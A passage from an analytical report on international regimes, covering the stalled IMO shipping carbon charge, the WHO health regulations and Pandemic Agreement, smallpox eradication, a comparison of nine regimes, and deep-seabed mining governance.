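The US government calls the charge a tax on American consumers and objects to creating a new bureaucracy to spend the proceeds. It proposes a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. Other critics doubt that enough clean fuel will be available. They have some evidence, since biofuels made up only 1.2 per cent of reported marine fuel in 2025. Supporters can answer that suppliers will not build capacity until shipowners have a reason to buy clean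 fuel.

Shipping companies are also divided. Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again* reports that some owners who invested heavily in ships powered by natural gas sided with the opponents. Industry was more united behind the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, partly because companies expected to profit from substitutes or to lose trade if their country stayed out.

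### Whether the opt-out rule can carry a charge

The opt-out rule has not yet failed, because it applies only after adoption and the proposal has not been adopted. Opponents prevented adoption on schedule by turning a large majority for the draft into a small majority for delay. It is hard to tell how much the American threats contributed, because war and worries about energy supply also changed governments' priorities between the two meetings. But the threats fell hardest on developing countries, whose votes the framework needed to reach a two-thirds majority.

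The right to opt out did little to reduce opposition from the United States, the strongest objector. UCL points out that the rules would still cover international shipping that serves a country that opts out. MARPOL requires parties to treat visiting ships from non-parties no more favourably than other ships. The United States relies heavily on foreign ships for its overseas trade, so its importers would bear part of the cost even if it refused the amendment. This makes the charge harder to evade, but it also gives a powerful state more reason to block adoption than to opt out.

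The fund seems to have caused more difficulty than the fuel standard. The December outline keeps emissions targets and a first compliance period starting in 2030, but makes it easier to avoid central payments. This fits the IMO's earlier experience with costly technical rules. It also resembles the ozone treaty, under which majorities can tighten limits over objections, though governments have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus.

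Governments could approve the new text in April 2027 and adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. If a two-thirds majority adopts it over American opposition, with mandatory payments into a fund and tacit acceptance, that would be strong evidence that a majority can impose such a charge. If governments instead agree by consensus on targets with voluntary payments, that would show much less, because they have accepted costly fuel rules before. A failed vote, another postponement or a switch to express acceptance would suggest that states will not accept being bound by default when a major power threatens retaliation.

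Even if the IMO adopted the rules in October 2027, the parties could object until at least August 2028, and the United States could press them to do so. The 57 delegations that voted for delay outnumber the 37 parties needed to block the charge, although a formal objection is a bigger step than a vote to wait. The rules could not take effect before February 2029, and port states would then have to decide whether to enforce them against ships from countries that had opted out.

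## Health: the International Health Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had an opt-out rule since its founding, and governments have used it to adopt binding rules on infectious disease. An objection exempts only the state that makes it, so a minority of states cannot block a rule for the rest. In shipping, by contrast, objections from a third of the parties stop an amendment for everyone.

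### Two ways to make health law

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, make binding law in two ways. Under Article 19, a two-thirds majority can adopt a treaty, which binds a member only once that member accepts it through its own constitutional process. Article 20 adds mild pressure by requiring each member to act on the treaty within eighteen months and to give its reasons if it does not accept.

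Under Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO Constitution, a simple majority of the Assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation before a deadline. This power covers only five technical subjects: quarantine and similar measures, the names of diseases, standards for diagnostic procedures, the safety and purity of medicines in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. On other health matters, the Assembly can only adopt treaties or make non-binding recommendations.

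Governments had a practical reason to accept the rule. They had concluded about a dozen quarantine conventions since the nineteenth century, each with different parties, so a ship could face different rules at every port. In 1951 the Assembly replaced these conventions with a single set of regulations, renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. The Assembly has used its power to adopt regulations on only one other subject, the naming of diseases and causes of death.

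The regulations have no end date. Unlike most treaties, they also have no exit clause that a member can use after missing the deadline to reject them.

### How SARS changed what governments would accept

By the 1990s the regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO depended on governments to notify it, as doc.surf's *International Health Regulations* explains. Governments often didn't report outbreaks because other countries overreacted. When India reported plague in 1994, several countries stopped flights and banned Indian goods, which by most estimates cost India more than a billion dollars. The Assembly asked for a revision in 1995, but the work moved slowly.

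SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It was not one of the three listed diseases, so China had no duty under the regulations to report it. Officials concealed the extent of the outbreak for months. In February 2003 an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it that July.

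The WHO responded without clear legal authority. It relied on unofficial reports, issued a global alert, criticised China in public and advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its advice on Toronto within a week.

Governments learned from this that concealment had failed to protect China's trade or reputation, because news of the outbreak spread by telephone and internet anyway. They also saw that the WHO would probably act in the next outbreak whether or not states gave it rules, and that new regulations could at least guarantee them a right to be consulted first. Bird flu, which had begun killing people in South-East Asia, kept the revision urgent. The Assembly adopted the revised regulations by consensus in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. No state rejected them, although the United States entered a reservation to protect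 the powers of its own states.

### What the 2005 regulations require

The revised regulations cover any event that could spread across borders, including chemical and radioactive hazards. AMP EID's *International Health Regulations (IHR) 2005* reports 196 parties.

| Subject | Duty or power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | States must be able to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks within five years | Extensions of up to four years |
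| Reporting | States must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing a serious event | No deadline for completing the assessment |
| Verification | States must reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks about unofficial reports | The WHO cannot send a team without consent |
| Emergency | The Director-General can declare an international emergency | Must consult the affected state and an expert committee |
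| Response | The Director-General recommends measures on travel, trade and treatment | Recommendations do not bind and expire after three months unless renewed |

Officials must report an event if they answer yes to at least two of four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? They must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS.

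The Director-General's power to declare an emergency is an unusual form of delegation. If the Director-General and the affected state cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General takes advice from the committee and then decides. An international official can therefore make a finding that may cost a country billions in lost trade, against its wishes and without any vote. At the IAEA, by contrast, a finding against a state needs a majority of the governments on its Board. The WHO may also share what it knows with other governments if a state refuses its help and the risk is large enough.

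States could accept this because the declaration requires very little of them. A government may impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds, and it must explain any measure that significantly disrupts international travel or trade. The regulations contain no penalties for concealing an outbreak or closing a border without good reason. Disputes can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

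These rules give states little incentive to report outbreaks. A state that reports an outbreak quickly may lose tourists and exports within days, and hiding it risks only embarrassment if others find out.

### Late reports and closed borders

Many governments failed to build the required capacities. By 2014, after the first extensions, only 64 states had told the WHO that they met the standard, based on their own assessments. Poor countries often lacked money for laboratories and trained staff, and rich countries had promised help without committing to an amount. This failure fits the managerial view of compliance well.

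*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection* (Chan et al., 2010) found that the typical delay between the start of an outbreak and its first public report roughly halved between 1996 and 2009. But much of this improvement came before the new regulations took effect, and the spread of the internet probably contributed.

COVID-19 exposed the weakness of the reporting duty. The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and the next day asked China to verify it. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. Its laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but a Shanghai team published the first genome only on 11 January, without official permission. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after the expert committee had split over whether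 it was one.

States have ignored the WHO's travel advice in each of the largest recent emergencies. *Domestic Politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2017) covers the 2009 influenza pandemic, and *Countries' Response to WHO's Travel Recommendations During the 2013–2016 Ebola Outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) covers Ebola. The UN World Tourism Organization tracked border restrictions during COVID-19.

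| Outbreak | The WHO's initial advice | What states did |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | Keep borders open | About a quarter of countries imposed travel or trade barriers |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 | No general ban on travel or trade | 58 of 187 countries went beyond the advice |
| COVID-19, 2020 | No travel or trade restrictions | 96 per cent of destinations had restrictions by early April |

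Worsnop argues that governments impose barriers to show voters that they are doing something. In her data, democracies with weak health systems were the most likely to impose them and the quickest to do so, because their voters had most reason to doubt that hospitals could cope. Her explanation fits the Ebola outbreak less well. Australia and Canada, both rich, stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, even though Canada had complained about much milder treatment of Toronto in 2003.

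Disregarding the advice against travel restrictions is not always bad for public health. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in 2020 and had far fewer deaths than most rich countries, and many experts now think the early advice was too rigid. But travel restrictions also penalize countries that report outbreaks honestly. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus within days of identifying it. Dozens of countries soon banned flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere.

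### The amendments of 2024

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad revision of the regulations, which WHO circulated to all parties. One change would have closed the gap in the 24-hour rule by giving states 48 hours to assess an event. That May the Assembly agreed only to speed up later amendments. They would take effect after 12 months instead of 24, and states would have 10 months to reject them instead of 18. Governments then submitted more than 300 proposals of their own.

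The Assembly adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024, and this fell well short of the most contentious proposals. The package creates a higher alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and requires each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. It also makes the WHO responsible for helping countries obtain vaccines and other products during an emergency.

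| Proposal | What states adopted |
|---|---|
| A 48-hour limit on assessing events | Nothing |
| An early alert for events short of an international emergency | Nothing |
| A new fund for developing countries | A mechanism to coordinate existing money |
| A body to examine compliance | A consultative committee open to all parties |
| Less freedom to impose extra travel measures | Help from the Director-General in talks between the states concerned |

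In its notice, WHO (2024) gave most parties until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter timetable, so they had until 19 March 2026. A late rejection would have no effect. The amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they intended to accept later. Canada has since accepted them, and they took effect there on 19 May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the WHO's plans. The shorter deadline thus led governments that supported the amendments to reject them.

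The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Three years earlier, under a previous administration, the United States had asked for a stronger text than the one it rejected. It lost nothing by rejecting the text, since states that reject an amendment remain bound by the older version. Different versions now apply to different states, and it is unclear what a declaration of a pandemic emergency means for a state that never accepted the term.

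Under the opt-out rule, the great majority of states, about 185, still became bound by the amendments without having to ratify them. Many might never have got round to ratifying. But the amendments require little of them, and much of the new language applies only as far as national law and available money allow.

### What remained of the pandemic treaty

The Assembly decided in December 2021 to negotiate a separate pandemic treaty. COVID-19 had shown that the regulations did not provide for sharing vaccines. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and many African countries waited months for their first large deliveries.

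The first full draft, of February 2023, asked states to spend at least 5 per cent of their health budgets on preparing for pandemics, to devote an unspecified share of national income to helping other states, and to support temporary patent waivers during a pandemic. The final agreement made none of these a firm duty.

To prevent pandemics, the United States and the European Union wanted strong duties to monitor disease, while African governments worried about the cost, according to GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes health research. The parties settled on duties that depend on each government's resources and domestic law. The last major dispute was over transferring technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), some governments wanted such transfers to be strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. Dawn reported in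 April 2025 that adding the words "mutually agreed" looked likely to settle the dispute.

A committee of the Assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to the People's Health Movement, a campaign group. The full Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 under Article 19, so it binds only states that choose to join. The only earlier treaty adopted under that article is the tobacco control convention of 2003.

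The agreement requires parties to plan for pandemics, strengthen monitoring and health systems, and cooperate on research and supply. It gives the WHO no authority to direct national laws or policies, or to make states ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* explains. Opponents in several countries had claimed that it would grant these powers. The WHO did not have them under the regulations either, so the clause ruling them out did not reduce its authority, but it helped governments answer critics at home.

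Third World Network, which supports developing countries' demands, complains that the text relies heavily on voluntary commitments for technology transfer, wider production and access to medical products. This criticism does not extend to the exchange of pathogens for vaccines, which negotiators left to an annex.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

Companies need samples of a new pathogen, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. Outbreaks often begin in countries that cannot make these products and may be the last able to buy them. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network in protest, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain for a vaccine that Indonesia could not afford. Four years of talks produced a scheme for influenza under which manufacturers that use the network's samples sign contracts to supply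 the WHO during a pandemic.

Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement would extend this idea to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. They would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for sale at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

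This would give a central body control over scarce goods in an emergency. Its authority would rest on legally enforceable contracts with companies, so it would not need to order a government to hand over vaccines. A government could still block exports from its territory, as several did during COVID-19.

The annex must define participating manufacturers and specify what countries must share. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The resolution sets this order under Article 31 of the agreement (WHO, 2025). After signature, 60 states must ratify the agreement for it to take effect (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

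This order protects developing countries. If states could ratify the main text first, rich countries might get better disease monitoring and lose interest in the exchange. But the order also leaves the pandemic negotiators with a finished treaty that they cannot use. The ozone negotiators did the opposite and began with a framework convention, which allowed an early start.

### The missed deadline and the talks since

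The resolution called for the annex by the May 2026 Assembly. Negotiators missed that date and asked for another year, or a special session if they finished earlier, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

Much of the dispute concerns genetic sequences, which anyone can copy once they are online. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported after the July round that developed countries want users to have anonymous access. Anonymous access would let researchers work without delay, but the WHO could not tell which company had used a sequence and owed something in return. Developing countries want every user to sign an enforceable contract first.

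African governments have proposed what they call a federated model. Samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would need an access agreement with that country or region and a contract with the WHO. This would give the source countries more control, but a company might need permission from several countries or regions during a fast-moving outbreak.

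Governments also disagree about when the duty to share should begin. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network report on the September round, describes a proposal to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The European Union fears that countries will otherwise keep quiet about a pathogen that poses no immediate threat. Others want to assess the risk before reporting, since scientists may find such a virus in remote wildlife. States have not agreed that sharing will be a legal obligation, and some developing countries refuse to accept one unless they also receive benefits in smaller outbreaks, before a pandemic begins.

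Each side wants a firm commitment from the other and flexibility for itself. The timing is also uneven, because a country hands over a virus at the start but receives vaccines months later, when the producing countries face pressure from their own voters. According to Cullinan, Pakistan's delegate told the November meeting that countries would share quickly when they could "see what comes back".

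The political declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in October 2026 had little effect on these disagreements. It welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and called for more cooperation, but it is not binding. Governments had planned to approve it by consensus on 25 September, but the United States and a few others objected. The Assembly then adopted it by 153 votes to 3, with New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining, according to allAfrica. Argentina, Israel and the United States, which had all rejected the 2024 amendments on political grounds, voted against it.

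The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators made progress on how to share benefits within a legally binding system and on the role of laboratories. They plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and hope to finish in time for the Assembly in May. States would then still have to ratify the Agreement. The tobacco convention, which needed only 40 ratifications, entered into force 21 months after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would start to apply in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began.

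### The United States leaves the WHO

President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of deferring to China. President Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025 and ended American participation in the treaty talks. The United States says it left on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News.

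The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the year, and the other members accepted this condition. The United States withdrew with about $260 million in dues unpaid, so it arguably did not meet its own condition, but the WHO had no way to make it stay or to collect the money.

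The most immediate loss was money, since the United States had been the largest contributor and most of what it gave was voluntary. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed, and agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. The WHO cut more than a fifth of its staff posts. The organisation survived, but it has fewer people to verify reports and help poor countries build the capacities that the regulations require.

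The legal effect is less clear, because the regulations allow states outside the WHO to become parties but contain no rule for a party that leaves the organisation. If the United States remains a party, it is bound by the 2005 text and should still report outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. Other governments would find it hard to enforce this, since the regulations have no penalties.

The absence of the United States also weakens the exchange in the Pandemic Agreement, because many of the largest vaccine makers are American. These companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, and would have reason to if that were the only way to obtain samples. But since late 2025 the United States has sought access to samples through aid deals with individual African governments. If American companies can get pathogens that way, they have less need to offer a fifth of their production in return.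 The ozone treaty's trade bans closed off this kind of outside option.

After the United States announced its withdrawal from the World Health Organization, Argentina announced its own in February 2025, but almost every other member stayed and agreed to pay more.

### Smallpox: a shared task that ended

The WHO's greatest success, eradicating smallpox, needed much less legal authority. The disease killed about three in ten of the people it infected. The Soviet Union proposed eradication to the Assembly in 1958, but progress was slow until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign with its own budget. Smallpox was then still established in about 30 countries and infected at least 10 million people a year.

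A small central team under the American doctor Donald Henderson set the strategy, checked the quality of vaccines and moved staff and supplies to where outbreaks were worst. National health services did most of the work. At first they tried to vaccinate entire populations, but they later learned that they could stop transmission by finding each case quickly and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

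No treaty required countries to join the smallpox eradication campaign, and the WHO could not punish those that refused. Eradication was a weakest-link good, meaning that every affected country had to succeed. But each also had a strong reason to rid itself of a deadly disease. The campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly a third. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop vaccinating. The United States alone had been spending well over $100 million a year to protect itself from smallpox. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated throughout, and both donated vaccine.

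The biology of smallpox also made eradication easier to verify. The virus infected only humans and caused a visible rash, and one vaccination gave long protection. International commissions could search a country for two years after its last known case and certify that the virus had gone. Governments were therefore asked for a few years of effort with a clear result, whereas the health regulations require them to maintain laboratories and report outbreaks indefinitely.

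An end date does not guarantee success. In 1988 the Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, but wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so health workers can miss the virus for months, and conflict has kept vaccinators out of some districts.

Cooperation on smallpox became harder once it required the leading states to give up their own stocks of the virus. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later revealed that the Soviet military had secretly produced large quantities of it. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia hold the remaining official stocks. In 1996 the Assembly set a date in June 1999 for destroying them, but both governments wanted to keep the virus for research, and the Assembly has postponed the decision ever since.

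## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The smallpox campaign succeeded without a treaty, but governments have usually relied on written obligations for tasks with no natural end. The table lists the terms of nine regimes and their condition in early December 2026.

| Regime | Duration and exit | Who has duties | What the central body decides, and how | Penalties | Leading states | Late 2026 |
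|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Unlimited since 1995; three months' notice after extraordinary events | About 190 states, on unequal terms | 35-member Board finds non-compliance by majority | Referral to the Security Council | Five may keep their weapons | In force; Iran keeps inspectors out of nearly all its plants |
| New START | Ten years plus five; three months' notice after extraordinary events | United States and Russia | Nothing; a joint commission worked by consensus | None | Equal duties | Expired in February |
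| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited; 90 days' notice after extraordinary events | 193 states, on equal terms | 41-member council can stop a challenge inspection only by three-quarters | Loss of voting rights; referral to the Security Council | Equal duties | In force; American and Russian declared stocks destroyed |
| Montreal Protocol | Unlimited; one year's notice after four years | 198 parties; developing countries get more time | Two-thirds, with majorities of both groups, can tighten limits for all | Loss of trade rights | Full duties | In force; fund reduced |
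| Kyoto Protocol | Unlimited, but targets for fixed periods; one year's notice | Industrialised countries that ratified | Committee could rule against a state without its consent | Deduction from the next budget | United States never joined | No targets since 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited; one year's notice after three years | Nearly all states | Nothing on national targets; other decisions by consensus | None | United States left in January | In force; no political statement at Antalya |
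| EU emissions cap | Unlimited; a member must leave the Union | EU members and a few neighbours | Majorities set the cap; a court settles disputes | Fines on firms and governments | Full duties | Working; second cap postponed |
| Shipping charge (proposed) | Unlimited; parties could object before it took effect | 111 parties to Annex VI | Two-thirds can adopt rules for all who do not object | Payments by ships; flag and port states enforce | United States opposes it | Not adopted |
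| International Health Regulations | Unlimited; no exit clause, but states can reject amendments | 196 parties | Director-General declares emergencies; a majority of the Assembly can amend | None | United States rejected the 2024 amendments | In force in two versions |

Apart from New START and Kyoto's targets, none of these duties has an end date, but the central bodies differ greatly in strength.

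### Testing the conditions

Theory suggested six conditions under which states might accept and keep such obligations. The ozone and health cases suggest a seventh, a recent shock. None of the seven turns out to be both necessary and sufficient.

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that low costs help keep states committed. Its parties kept tightening their limits while substitutes were cheap. Canada, by contrast, left Kyoto when staying would have cost it billions. But the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons even though the work cost far more than expected. A low cost also does not guarantee that a state will stay, since the United States is leaving the climate convention, which costs it very little.

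Verification mattered most between nuclear rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted deep limits once each could count the other's missiles. The best counterexample is the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors. Finke counts 189 parties, none of which has used its right to leave on three months' notice. Yet the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party. Defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. States will evidently sign an unverified ban, and some may sign more readily because nobody will check. Verification has more to do with whether they comply than with whether they sign.

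The ozone treaty is also the best evidence that penalising outsiders works, because its trade bans gave exporters such as South Korea a strong reason to join. The proposed shipping charge would have reached countries that opted out, but the United States threatened its supporters. Members can safely penalise an outsider only if the outsider cannot do them more harm in return.

Payments helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty. In shipping, however, the proposed central fund became one of the main obstacles to agreement. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations now argue that any mandatory contribution falls outside the pollution annex. If they prevail, supporters would need another legal basis and could lose the advantage of the opt-out rule. Payments also depend on donors, who have become less generous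 even to the ozone fund.

The two referrals of Iran to the Security Council are the clearest evidence that the consent of leading states matters, because Russia and China supported the first but could block any penalty after the second. But the 2024 health amendments took effect for most states even though the United States rejected them. Such consent probably matters less for health rules because early reports of an outbreak help other countries even if one large country stays out, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons achieves little disarmament unless the states that have them join.

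States found the first step easier when they could later revise the treaty or leave it. The ozone treaty began with modest cuts, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year trial. But leading powers have sometimes agreed not to leave for a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships of the five main naval powers, and none could leave before the end of 1936. Finke considers it relatively successful, though several parties broke its spirit or its terms. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. The health regulations go further because they have no exit clause, and no state rejected the 2005 version.

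Several breakthroughs came soon after a shock. SARS revived a stalled revision of the health regulations, whereas COVID-19, a much larger shock, produced a Pandemic Agreement that states still cannot sign. Most governments drew the same lesson from SARS, but COVID-19 left rich and poor countries with opposing grievances. A shock can get governments to negotiate, but they still have to agree on who pays and who benefits.

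### Two patterns and their exceptions

Governments seem to accept unlimited duration more readily than central authority, probably because an exit clause lets them leave a treaty that has no end date. Some of the most serious commitments states make are among the quickest to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological weapons ban have no end date, but each requires only three months' notice to withdraw. By comparison, Finke finds that four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

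Italy and West Germany were an exception to this pattern in 1968. They were prepared to accept international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty but resisted an unlimited term, even though the treaty would let them withdraw. A right to withdraw is useful only if a state can exercise it without serious consequences. A country that left the treaty would signal to its neighbours that it might want nuclear weapons. Similarly, a government can get out of the European emissions cap only by leaving the European Union.

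Central bodies also seem to gain the power to monitor first, to make rules later and to punish last. The IAEA can inspect but cannot create new duties for states, and the test-ban network monitors explosions although its treaty is not in force. Of the nine regimes, only the European Union can fine a government.

The ozone and shipping treaties reverse the first two steps. Their members let majorities make binding rules but leave most of the monitoring to national governments. Economic agreements in Koremenos's sample are a similar exception, since they provide for punishment far more often than for monitoring by an international organisation.

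The risk that inspectors will discover secrets could explain the difference. Shipowners can recover some of the cost of a fuel rule, but once an inspector has learned a state's secret, the state cannot make it secret again. Perhaps governments first give up the powers they least mind losing in a given field. This is plausible but hard to test, because once states have granted a power, it is easy to say they did not much mind losing it.

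### Deep-seabed mining as a check

Both patterns come from the cases that seem to confirm them, so it helps to test them on another regime, the one governing deep-sea minerals. Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where no country has jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared minerals in such areas the common heritage of humankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them.

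The Authority was to license miners and run its own mining company, called the Enterprise. Few international bodies have had so much formal power. The design resembled the 1946 American plan for an authority that would itself own atomic plants.

The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. The United Nations says industrialised countries raised most of the objections to the mining provisions. After four years of talks, governments settled on new terms in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

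| Subject | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members must finance its first mine | No duty to finance any mine; it must start with joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if the open market cannot supply it | The Authority may only ask miners and their governments to cooperate |
| Production | A ceiling to protect mines on land | No ceiling |
| Votes in the Council | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Usually two-thirds, unless a majority in any chamber objects |
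| Later changes to the system | Three-quarters of the parties could eventually impose them on the rest | That procedure no longer applies |

A chamber is a group of Council members with a common interest, such as four of the largest investors in seabed mining. Three of those four can block most decisions. The agreement also made approval the default for mining plans that the Authority's technical commission recommends. The Council must approve such a plan unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. The agreement even reserved a Council seat for the country with the largest economy, in case the United States joined.

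Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, concluded that these terms in effect substantially amended the convention and removed the obstacle to membership for the main industrialised powers. Germany and Britain joined, and the Authority now has more than 170 members. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the convention. In 2012, 34 senators, just enough to defeat a treaty, said they would oppose the convention.

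The convention has no end date and allows withdrawal on one year's notice. States with mining technology accepted the lack of an end date only after the others had weakened the central body, which fits the pattern for duration. The case fits the pattern for the order of powers less well, because the Authority could license miners and write rules long before there was any mining to monitor. The American refusal to join also qualifies the condition about leading states, since governments conceded most of what the United States wanted and still did not secure its membership.

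Membership placed almost no burden on most states while seabed mining was unprofitable. The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001 but no commercial mining. Members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining and will continue into 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause by July 2026, while others complained about the delay.

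The Trump administration has meanwhile given companies a way to bypass the Authority. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to speed up permits under a 1980 law that Congress intended as a stopgap until states agreed on the convention. In January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining permits at the same time.

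The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that parts of this area overlap areas where the firm's other subsidiaries hold contracts from the Authority. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

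Alberts and Alegría calculate in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that companies have already sought or received American rights over an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the one the Authority has set aside for mining there. NOAA has said that mining is a freedom of the high seas, as long as a state shows reasonable regard for the interests of others. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this.

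At the July meeting the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that they could not agree to ask the law of the sea tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention, and decided only to keep working on a possible request. The Authority has more influence over companies that hold its contracts. It has been examining possible breaches by contractors, and two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries have taken it to the tribunal over the procedure. A company that relied only on an American permit would escape that supervision, though it might struggle to sell its minerals in countries that regard the permit as unlawful.

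### The limits of comparing a few cases

Nine regimes are too few to show which of the seven conditions explain the outcomes. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. The ozone treaty had nearly all of the conditions: cheap substitutes, trade bans, payments, American leadership, rules that members could revise and the discovery of the ozone hole. It is impossible to tell from that case alone which of them were necessary.

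The cases are also not independent. Governments modelled the chemical weapons organisation on the IAEA and copied the ozone treaties when they began work on climate. The same few powers negotiated most of the treaties, so a dispute between the United States and Russia can weaken several regimes in the same year and look like separate failures.

Most of these regimes are famous, which can bias the comparison in both directions. Famous cases tend to involve hard problems, on which agreement is unusually difficult, but also proposals that got far enough to produce a text. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method of verifying the biological weapons ban for fear of exposing companies' secrets. As a result, there is no inspectorate to study. Governments presumably abandoned many other ideas before negotiations began. Leaving out these failed proposals makes states look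 more willing to accept central authority than they are.

Comparisons within one regime are more reliable than comparisons between regimes because fewer other things differ. For example, under the same procedure, the shipping organisation adopted costly fuel standards but did not adopt a central charge. Similarly, the same Board referred Iran twice, with different support from the great powers. Still, the two referrals were separated by twenty years and two military campaigns, and the United States threatened other governments over the charge but not over the earlier fuel standards.

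### One government or a wider change?

In 2026 the United States left the WHO and the Paris Agreement and gave notice that it would leave the climate convention. One explanation is who was president, since Donald Trump ordered all three withdrawals and Joe Biden had reversed two similar decisions in 2021.

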